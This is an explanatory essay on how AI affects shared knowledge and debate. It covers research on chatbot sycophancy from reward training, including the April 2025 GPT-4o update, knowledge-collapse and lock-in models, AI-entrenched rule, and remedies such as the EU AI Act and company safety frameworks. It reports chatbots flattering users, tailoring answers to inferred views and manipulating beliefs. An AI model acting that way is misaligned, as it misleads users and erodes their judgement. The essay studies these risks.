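Sycophancy in chatbots is partly an accidental result of how developers train them. In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites research showing that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one. The scoring model then learns to give higher scores to answers that agree with the user.

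Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose that people choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a standard simplified model of this training, a chatbot that used to agree with its users half the time will end up with

odds of agreeing = 1.5ᵏ

where *k* is how strongly the training pushes the chatbot towards high scores. If *k* is 1, it will agree 60% of the time. If *k* is 5, the odds are about 7.6 to 1, and it will agree 88% of the time.

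OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, shows how this can happen. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

That admission also implies that other rewards can restrain flattery. *Via Negativa* argues that no amount of data on people's preferences could remove the problem, but developers don't have to train on preferences alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they picked the answers it scored highest, the share that risked disempowering users barely changed, so the scoring model neither encouraged such answers nor reliably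 discouraged them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that most evidence on flattery is observational and often cannot show whether the learned reward, the training method or both are responsible.

Companies may also hesitate to make a chatbot more critical. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective version of a chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a very flattering version 4.47. The ordinary version's ratings did not clearly differ from those of the very flattering version, so a company might lose some goodwill by making its chatbot more critical but gain little by making it more flattering.

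### Does flattery make people more certain?

A chatbot can make someone overconfident without saying anything false. Suppose the renter thinks there is a 50% chance that most local landlords break the law, and she asks for examples. If she considers each example twice as likely to turn up if her suspicion is true, five examples will raise her confidence to 97%. But a chatbot that looks only for examples that fit her suspicion could probably find five whether or not it is true, so they should hardly change her mind. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse this problem mathematically and warn that such a chatbot can "manufacture certainty". They also had people guess the rule behind sequences of numbers. Random examples of the rule exposed wrong guesses, but examples chosen to fit a person's guess did not.

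In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts about quarrels from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models' replies supported the writer 51% of the time. In a trial, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people whose chatbot supported them rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to make amends, than those whose chatbot criticised them.

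This trial had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may have come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral chatbot in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. People who discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who used a neutral one. Flattery also did not reduce their intellectual humility compared with the neutral chatbot. However, Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral answers as approval, so a neutral chatbot may raise certainty too.

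Flattery may have more effect on political opinions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme and made people overconfident, based on three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. According to PsyPost's *sycophantic chatbots inflate peoples perceptions that they are better than average*, flattery also improved people's opinions of themselves. The three-week trial found no clear increase in how favourably people compared themselves with the average person, so this effect may depend on the subject or fade with time.

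Knowing that a chatbot flatters may not protect people much. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The trial could not rule out a small benefit from the warning, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

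### Companions and the stories people tell about themselves

People learn who they are partly through conversation. When a friend calls someone brave for raising a problem at work, she gains a way to understand what she did. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) argues that a chatbot can do the same, and so shape the story she tells about herself. For example, a student who talks to a chatbot every night about his faith may come to describe his doubts in the chatbot's words. This is plausible, but the support for it is philosophical argument rather than measurement.

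Experiments on AI companions have mostly measured loneliness and relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat daily with Replika, a popular companion, or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the results for the 183 participants. After 21 days, the companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it that way reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with others.

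The trial is reassuring about people assigned to use a companion for three weeks, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out and keep it for years. According to the full title of *Living with AI Companions* (2026), sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". This does not establish that companionship causes lower well-being, because people who are already unhappy and isolated may be more likely to keep a companion.

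In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent just as much time with other people, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, which may have made ordinary conversation seem less rewarding. The 0.19-point difference is small, but it appeared even though the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 55% most wanted to continue with the flattering one.

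### Systems that speak for a person or model a mind

Sharma's team found a group of about 50 cases in which users had sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and the researchers report the phrase "it wasn't me". This differs from losing a personal writing style, because the message could commit the sender to a break-up or an accusation they didn't mean.

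*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical systems that go further by modelling how a particular person thinks. In one invented case, a designer called Maya has a "twin" built from her emails and meetings. It answers colleagues in her name, agrees to deadlines she would have questioned and softens her objections, so her colleagues may come to see her as more compliant than she is.

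In the other case, a clinic tests treatments on a model of a patient called Diego before trying them on him. Diego says involving his family would do harm, but the model predicts it would help, and his therapist must decide which to believe. If the clinic lacks data about Diego, the system might use data about "patients like Diego" instead and treat what is typical of the group as true of him.

A chatbot could make a similar substitution in conversation. Chatbots already adjust political answers to the views they infer a user holds, and one that had classed the renter as a tenant might keep giving her the arguments tenants usually like. She might then come to see herself mainly as a tenant, even if she hoped to buy a flat. None of these studies tested whether answers tailored to a group strengthen people's attachment to it. The twins are also hypothetical, though companies already sell personalised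 AI versions of their customers. *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes mock-ups of a more hopeful use, a chatbot that speaks as the user's future self after a current difficulty has been resolved.

### Thinking with tools and other people

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) notes that earlier tools such as writing and arithmetic moved some mental work outside the head, and that people often reorganised their thinking as a result instead of thinking less. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, yet few people now think literacy has made people less intelligent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' problem-solving. It also cites research linking the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, but as with the surveys on critical thinking, cause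 and effect may run the other way, because people whose memory is failing may give up their devices.

The calculator studies are good evidence that a tool can do part of a task without ruining the user's ability to do the rest. But Yang and colleagues pointed out that chatbots can take over judgements as well as sums. Gutoreva and colleagues share that worry, though they object more to delegation without clear limits than to delegation itself. They suggest requiring systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

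Some users say that chatbots help them work out what they think. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one user of an AI companion described testing views they were still forming in conversation and said, "I can articulate feelings I have about identity or ethics". Such practice might help someone who struggles to explain a belief to a sceptical family become more independent. Another user had become more confident and more eager for human company, but could not say whether this came from working through personal problems or from the AI's constant praise.

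## Could a loss of shared knowledge or free debate become permanent?

People can undo much of the harm that AI might do to their judgement. A student who copied answers from a chatbot can relearn fractions, and societies can recover too, though more slowly. A false belief that people correct after ten years usually does far less damage than one they hold for centuries, so whether a loss of shared knowledge or free debate would be catastrophic depends largely on whether it could become permanent.

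A false belief held by nearly everyone in a country could become permanent only if open dissent, rival sources, changes of ruler and the ability to notice error all failed and never recovered. Suppose the belief is about the effects of the country's rent law. A landlord or tenant might openly say that it is false, or a foreign newspaper might print figures that the national ones left out. A new government might have no reason to defend its predecessor's law, or officials might count the empty flats and notice the mistake. Any one of these safeguards might help to restore the others, as one small cable channel did in Peru.

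Researchers call such a state *lock-in*, meaning that values, beliefs or rulers have become very hard to change. It could happen even if no ruler wanted it.

### How better advice could reduce shared knowledge

People might stop producing the knowledge that everyone relies on. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They assume that a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how tenancy law works, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as what one's lease says. A renter who works through a dispute with her landlord learns about both. If she posts what she found on a tenants' forum, other people learn from it too. But she does the work for her own sake, so the benefit to strangers doesn't lead her to do more of it.

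An AI adviser that reads a renter's lease and recommends what to do gives her most of what she wanted from studying it herself, so she studies less. Her decision this month may well be better, but she and thousands of others stop posting on a renters' forum, which leaves less for next year's renters and for the AI systems that learn from it. Laws and markets also change, so shared knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. A lease is hard to interpret without knowing the law, so as shared knowledge shrinks, studying one's own lease becomes less useful and people do even less of it.

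In the model, *X* is the stock of shared knowledge, measured by how precisely people can estimate facts that matter to everyone. Each person puts an amount of effort *e* into learning, and *I* people pool what they learn. One unit of effort adds λ to shared knowledge, and Σ² is how fast the world changes. From one period to the next,

next *X* = 1 / [Σ² + 1/(*X* + λ*Ie*)]

People choose how much effort *e* to make by weighing the better decisions it brings against the burden of making it. They make more effort when *X* is high, and less when AI advice about their own situation is accurate.

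The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in the reward for learning. If it is below 4, more accurate advice lowers shared knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. If it is above 4, there is a tipping point. Knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above that point and dwindles towards nothing if it starts below, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. (An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used the term for a narrowing of knowledge towards the most common views.) More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy the high level disappears and knowledge collapses from any starting point.

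An invented example shows how sudden this could be. Suppose the elasticity is 5, Σ² is 0.25, and the new knowledge in each period is 4 × (*pr*)⁵. Here *p*, which rises with *X*, is the chance that shared knowledge gives someone a good enough answer to a general question, and *r* is the share of the reward for learning that remains once AI gives advice. This simplifies the model by ignoring diminishing returns to a person's own effort.

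| Cut in the reward for learning | Immediate fall in effort | Long-run chance of a good enough answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 82% |
| 10% | 41% | 70% |
| 14% | 53% | 54% |
| 15% | 56% | Falls towards zero |

Going from 14% to 15% barely changes anyone's effort at first, but it removes the level at which knowledge could have settled.

A collapse of shared knowledge could also become irreversible. In this example, if the chance of a good enough answer fell below about 16%, people would have too little shared knowledge to make learning worthwhile, and switching off the AI would not restore it. But even if nobody learned anything new, knowledge would take more than 90 periods to fall that far. A period has no set length in the model, but people would have many chances to notice that their answers were getting worse.

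Because the model has a tipping point, the best policy when knowledge has fallen too low is for a regulator to suppress personalised AI advice completely, so that people have to learn for themselves again. Once knowledge has recovered, the regulator allows the advice but permanently limits its accuracy, for example by adding random errors. Some AI advice can make people better off, but very accurate advice makes them worse off in the long run. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help, though with diminishing returns. When *I* is large, multiplying it by ten raises the critical accuracy by only a fixed amount.

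### Would people stop learning?

An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut people's effort by more than a third. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out that nobody has measured this elasticity, although the prediction of collapse depends on it. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to be less elastic where institutions require a minimum level of learning, as medical schools do.

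The basic model also assumes that AI never adds general knowledge of its own. When Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption, shared knowledge no longer falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level. How much AI can add depends on the subject. AI systems can discover new mathematics because a computer can check the proofs, but someone still has to count flats and talk to tenants to find out what a rent cap did to a city.

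In the equation, people who would study anyway have the same effect as an AI system that adds knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical, all make the same choice, and live in generations that don't overlap, and argues that more realistic people would change its results about stability. Real societies contain enthusiasts, and they pay statisticians and academics to produce general knowledge, which in the model is only a by-product of people solving their own problems. A steady contribution from even a few specialists would keep shared knowledge above zero. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely, but the milder result, in which society settles at a lower level of shared knowledge, depends on fewer doubtful assumptions.

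Some evidence suggests that people contribute less to public sites once they can ask a chatbot. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar pattern on Wikipedia. These findings measure activity rather than knowledge. The public lost little if programmers had already answered the missing questions many times, but it lost more if experts stopped writing up solutions to new problems.

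### When people and models learn from each other

A society could also get stuck on a false belief while it keeps producing information. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen through the feedback loop between people and language models.

In the paper's mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate something unknown, such as how many flats a rent cap will remove from the market. Each person keeps receiving honest but imprecise measurements. They don't talk to one another, but they all tell an AI system their current estimate and how sure they are of it, and the system combines the estimates and reports back. A renter in the group receives a report that partly reflects her own estimate, but she treats it as independent confirmation and becomes more confident. The system then factors her greater confidence into what it reports to everyone.

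Let *n* be the number of people, *a* how much the system trusts each person, and *b* how much each person trusts the system, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. If *n* × *a* × *b* is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, each echo is stronger than the last, and confidence grows so fast that new measurements hardly matter and the group settles on a false estimate. With 100 people, values of *a* and *b* just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

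This makes lock-in look easier than it probably is. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows. If an AI system divided a total trust of 1 equally among its *n* users, *a* would be 1/*n* and the product would be *b*, so lock-in would require people to trust the system more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out fact-checkers and anything the system learns from sources other than its users.

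Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process, using one hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play people with opinions taken from Reddit. Another copy played an authority that summarised those opinions and reported them back. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions bunched near one extreme. Burn-Murdoch's simulation produced the opposite result, but his chatbots had positions of their own, while this authority only passed on its followers' opinions. Qiu and colleagues also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so their simulation shows what can happen when nothing interrupts the loop.

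To study real people, the team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. The hypothesis predicts this if the new versions had learned from people whom the old ones had influenced. When the team followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety fell after the switches, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

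Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they are not certain what caused the drops. People may use a new version differently, for example for more coding and less conversation. Also, someone who writes about fewer moral questions may still hold the same moral views as before.

If such loops exist, using several systems might weaken them. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues model AI systems that learn from a population's beliefs and feed them back to it. In their model, systems trained on local or specialised data reliably improved what people learned, while replacing them with a single global system made learning worse on at least one subject. A global system that updated too quickly did not reliably improve learning.

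### Rival groups with their own AI

Having several AI systems would help less if each served only people who already agreed with it. In *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, which he labels speculative fiction, Gooen (2025) imagines an America in 2028 where the populist right, the far left and the centre each have their own assistant. The most accurate assistant is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, so few people use it, and at least one rival has learned to make its own users distrust the accurate one.

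The assistants bet against one another on their users' behalf, and the accurate one wins at first. The others then adopt its views on facts that anyone can soon check, but still disagree on questions that are hard to test. They compete for undecided people until almost everyone with money or influence has settled on one of them. As AI becomes more powerful, people hand more of their decisions and resources to the assistants, and the divisions become stable.

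Qiu's formula indicates how much trust this would take. For one person with a personal assistant, *n* is 1, so *a* × *b* must exceed 1. The user and the assistant would have to trust each other more than their own information. This would be hard for someone who also has friends and newspapers, but a sycophantic assistant would make the condition easier to meet.

Gooen asks how much of an advantage honest systems would have in persuading people. In the persuasion experiments, inventing information did not help a model persuade. This is only slightly encouraging, because choosing facts selectively might still help.

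In the future Gooen describes, no ruler silences anyone, and each group can hear that the others disagree. People also still face the consequences of their mistakes. If a group's assistant was wrong about economics, its city might go bankrupt and some of its members might switch. The group's beliefs would be more likely to last if the assistant also managed its money well enough to protect it from such failures. That would require AI much more capable than a persuasive chatbot.

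### How earlier regimes lost control

Rulers who controlled information have lost that control in several ways.

| Regime | How its control ended | What it had failed to eliminate |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany, 1945 | Foreign armies defeated it | Outside rivals |
| Spain, 1975 to 1977 | Francisco Franco died, and the king he had chosen to succeed him allowed free elections | A successor with different aims |
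| Soviet Union, late 1980s | Mikhail Gorbachev relaxed censorship to help his reforms, and criticism went further than he had intended | Leaders who could admit mistakes |
| East Germany, 1989 | Huge crowds protested, and the security forces did not fire on them | Dependence on people who could refuse orders |
| Peru, 2000 | A small cable channel showed Montesinos paying a bribe | A rival source of news |

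Access to the truth was rarely enough by itself. Many East Germans had watched West German television for decades before 1989. Their government fell after the Soviet Union made clear it would no longer send troops to save it, and after thousands of people had left through Hungary.

The table also includes only regimes that lost control, so it leaves out North Korea, where one family has ruled since 1948, through the deaths of two leaders, while keeping most foreign news out. This shows that a government can control information for generations without AI. But North Korea is small and relies heavily on trade with China, and its censorship doesn't stop the rest of the world from learning and arguing.

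### Could AI remove the causes of change?

People who fear permanent rule think AI could help a ruler keep power in ways that earlier rulers could not. Machines could replace the soldiers and workers who might refuse orders. A ruler could train an AI system to pursue his aims after his death. A state with much better AI than any other could defeat or dominate its rivals.

The argument about labour depends on how complete the automation is. A ruler with an automated army might still need people to repair its machines, run power stations and make computer chips. If a thousand technicians did work that once took a million people, each of them would have more power to disrupt it. Citizens would lose this leverage only if machines could also maintain and replace one another. The ruler would then depend on the machines to obey him, and if they stopped, he might lose power, but his subjects would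 not necessarily regain any.

AI could preserve a ruler's aims more faithfully than a human heir. Franco could not stop his successor from changing course. Software doesn't age, and a ruler could keep identical copies and compare them to detect changes. However, even an exactly copied instruction can be ambiguous. An order to "protect the nation's traditions" would need interpreting a century later, when people faced choices its author never imagined. Whoever had the authority to interpret the order or retrain the system could change the regime. The ruler could prevent this by giving nobody that authority, but then nobody could correct the system's mistakes.

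Ending outside rivalry may be the hardest part of making such a loss permanent. One state would have to dominate all the others, or every major power would have to become locked in and leave the other powers alone. As long as rivals exist, a government that believes its own propaganda may fall behind them. AI could reduce this risk by giving the ruler accurate advice and the public a false account. But the ruler would still have to want accurate advice, and many dictators have not wanted it.

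These causes of change overlap, so removing one or two may not be enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 20% chance of losing control in any decade, and that refusal by its own people, a change of aims and outside rivals contribute equally and independently to that chance. Half of such regimes would lose control within about 31 years. If AI removed two of the causes completely, half would still lose control within about 93 years. If AI weakened all three enough to cut the total chance to 1% a decade, half would still be in control after almost 700 years. A bad regime that lasted that long would be catastrophic, even if it were not literally permanent.

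The argument therefore implies that permanent rule is conceivable, but only with AI that is far more capable and more reliably obedient than a chatbot that can change some people's minds about a policy such as a rent cap. Control of information is secondary in this argument, since a ruler with such AI might not need to persuade anyone.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk how much harm to expect by 2030 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

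On average, the experts gave concentrated power an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe (plausible range 12.1% to 24.8%) if governments and companies took no extra precautions. They estimated that pragmatic, cost-effective precautions would reduce this to 11%. They gave false or misleading information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe without extra precautions (8.9% to 18.1%). When asked separately for their three greatest concerns among all 24 risks, 23.5% of the experts chose concentrated power, 22.1% chose large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 21.6% chose "loss of consensus reality", in which personalised misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the world.

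These percentages are not estimates of the chance of permanent harm. The severity scale counted "authoritarian lock-in" and a global breakdown of truth and trust as catastrophic, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, from which the world could recover. The experts' comments suggest that this affected their ratings. One expert justified a high rating for false information partly by the cost of scams, and gave the threshold for a catastrophe as $20 billion. Another supported a rating for concentrated power by noting that ten companies made up 38% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the kinds of harm at each level may not be equally bad.

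The experts may also have been unusually worried. Many had volunteered or been recommended by colleagues, and they rated only risks in which they claimed expertise. Eighty claimed expertise in concentrated power and 71 in false information. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject specialists gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters did. The panel gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. In a comment on Slattery's 2026 post *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked whether the answers would have differed much if the question had covered every source of risk, not just AI. If not, the experts may have been blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

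The ratings are more useful as a guide to specialists' worries. Concentrated power ranked near the top both for severity and as a general concern, so the fear extends beyond a few writers. Its lead over false information is less certain, because the plausible ranges overlap. The five-year horizon also limits what the survey can show about permanence. If a government used AI to silence its opponents in 2029, nobody could tell by 2030 whether its control would last for ten years or for centuries.

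## Would the proposed remedies reduce control over information or increase it?

By the time anyone could prove that a loss of free debate was permanent, it would be too late to prevent it. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore begun to act on weaker evidence. Most of their remedies give somebody new power over information, so a remedy for one danger can make another worse.

| Remedy | Danger it addresses | Who gains power |
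|---|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative AI | Deception that harms people | Regulators and courts, who decide what counts as manipulation |
| Labels on AI content | Fakes, and machines that pose as people | Hardly anyone, though publishers with editors get an exemption |
| Risk assessments for large platforms | Feeds that damage elections or public debate | The European Commission |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | Highly manipulative models | The companies |
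| Published rules, audits and data access | Hidden slant | Auditors and researchers, and whoever chooses them |
| Choice among models and rankings | Control by one owner | Users, and companies that are good at pleasing them |
| AI tools for checking claims and forecasting | Error and confusion | Whoever builds the tool that people trust |

### Europe's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a regulator has to show that a company supplied or used an AI system that employs subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The regulator must also show that the techniques have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide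 something they otherwise would not have. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban does not require anyone to intend the manipulation. One example in the guidelines is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data, so the ban could in principle cover a chatbot that learned them by accident.

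The ban fits political slant less well. Suppose a company secretly told its chatbot to argue for a rent cap before a referendum. A regulator might easily show that the instruction was deceptive, but would struggle to show that it changed how people voted, since hidden persuasion moved about one person in 100, if any, in the eight-week experiment on basic income. The regulator would also have to argue that voting for a rent cap caused somebody significant harm. The Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, and Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that lawful persuasion falls outside it. European Partnership for Democracy's *Prohibited artificial intelligence practices under the AI Act* criticizes the Commission's guidelines for containing no concrete examples about elections.

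One advantage of this narrowness is that an official who dislikes rent caps cannot use the ban against a chatbot just because it argues for them. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out, so courts may eventually read the law more broadly or narrowly.

The Act has stricter requirements for AI systems intended to influence elections or voters, but these do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The word "intended" may also exclude many systems. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, even software that aims political advertisements at small groups of voters hardly fits the definition. A general assistant with a hidden slant would probably fit it even less, because its maker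 would say it was intended to answer questions.

### Labels

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has also required companies to disclose their use of AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, developers must make sure people know when they are talking to a machine. They must also add machine-readable marks to their systems' output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. The July amendment gave developers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review or editorial control.

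eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* (2026) describes a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply with the EU's labelling rules. The advertising industry lobbied against heavy labelling, and Startmag's *Here's how the EU watered down the rules on labels for deepfakes* reports that the final guidelines apply more narrowly than the draft.

To enforce a labelling rule, officials have to establish only whether a machine made a video, not whether the video is true. But the people who faked Joe Biden's voice in New Hampshire would have been very unlikely to label their calls, and a forger can use an open-weight model that doesn't mark its output. Labels also don't help a council that receives too many AI-written letters. The duty to disclose covers professional use, as PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* explains, so it doesn't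 apply to a tenant who writes to her council.

Knowing that a machine wrote something also doesn't stop it from persuading people. Participants in the American, Canadian and Polish election experiments knew that an AI would try to change their minds, and it often did. In the trial of warning banners, people trusted a flattering chatbot less but remained just as sure they were in the right. Interface, a think tank, calls disclosure a useful first step but argues that it isn't enough by itself to protect individuals or society.

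### What large platforms owe to public debate

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, covers feeds and search results. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess whether their services endanger elections or civic debate, reduce any risks they find, and pay for a yearly independent audit. The July amendment to the AI Act gave the Commission power over AI systems that are part of such a service or qualify as one themselves. Under the amendment, these risk assessments are the first step in examining those systems.

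The Commission has used the law against TikTok. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after an outsider, Călin Georgescu, unexpectedly came first with the help of a large TikTok following. Eleven days later, the Commission opened formal proceedings. According to its announcement, quoted in *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, it would examine whether coordinated or automated accounts could exploit TikTok's recommender system, and how the company handled political advertising.

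Opening a case shows that the Commission is willing to enforce the law, but not that enforcement makes elections safer. The best evidence that platforms can reduce a risk quickly comes from Facebook's emergency measures in 2020, when untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about a quarter. Experiments with feeds have mostly found small effects on political attitudes, so the benefit to elections may be small too.

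This law gives the Commission a good deal of influence, even though assessing risk does not require it to rule on individual posts. A platform that fears a fine may demote lawful posts that officials seem to dislike, and the people who wrote them may never find out. The law provides some protection, because companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court and the Commission must respect fundamental rights, including free expression.

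### How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion

AI companies also set rules for themselves. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion among other dangerous capabilities. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

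OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it promised to address persuasion instead through the Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The blogger TheZvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI from doing its part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change. He complained that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). This matters for persuasion because Hackenburg and colleagues showed that extra training can make a model considerably more persuasive.

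OpenAI returned manipulation to its documents a year later, apparently because of the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and includes election interference in the definition. The framework describes three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory". The company prefers to monitor how people use a model after release rather than test it beforehand.

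Monitoring makes sense against a foreign agency that runs hundreds of accounts, because the pattern appears only when the accounts are in use. It would not restrain OpenAI, because the company would be monitoring its own conduct.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the dangers covered by its safety framework. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, also labelled exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, Google would have to show that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, arguing that manipulation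 does harm slowly and society can defend itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) tests how close a model is to the threshold by comparing people who talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, people who talk to a model without such instructions, and people who use no AI. It measures both how often a model tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds. It sensibly distinguishes harmful manipulation from rational persuasion, but this leaves a gap. A chatbot that argued for a rent cap with accurate, carefully selected facts would seem to be using rational persuasion, and arguments full of facts were among the most persuasive in the British experiments.

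Two features also weaken Google's framework as a protection against concentrated power. In it, Google treats misuse mainly as something outsiders do, and says background checks and limits on access are enough to deal with insiders. Those measures might stop a rogue engineer, but not an order from the head of the company. Google may also accept a risky model if rivals already offer an equally capable one with weaker safeguards, because one more would add little danger. If every company reasoned like this, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

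### Checks from outside

Publishing system prompts and model rules places little burden on companies and gives the government no say over content, but it cannot reveal a slant that came from post-training.

Independent auditors can look for such a slant, provided they can agree on what a neutral answer would be. An auditor could ask a chatbot to write the best case for a rent cap and then the best case against it, and compare the length, the sources and the number of warnings. The auditor doesn't need to know who is right to do this. But a chatbot could pass the test and still favour one side when somebody asks what rent caps do. To judge that answer, the auditor needs a standard, such as the view of most economists or the midpoint of public opinion, and the choice of standard may decide the result. A government that appointed a single official auditor would be choosing the standard for everybody.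 Several auditors would probably disagree, but if they published their methods, readers could see why.

Researchers also need data that companies hold, as the dispute over Meta's emergency measures showed. The Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right to some platform data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public posts. Chatbot conversations are harder to share because they are private. A company could run the researchers' analysis itself and release only the totals, but the researchers would have to trust it to do so honestly.

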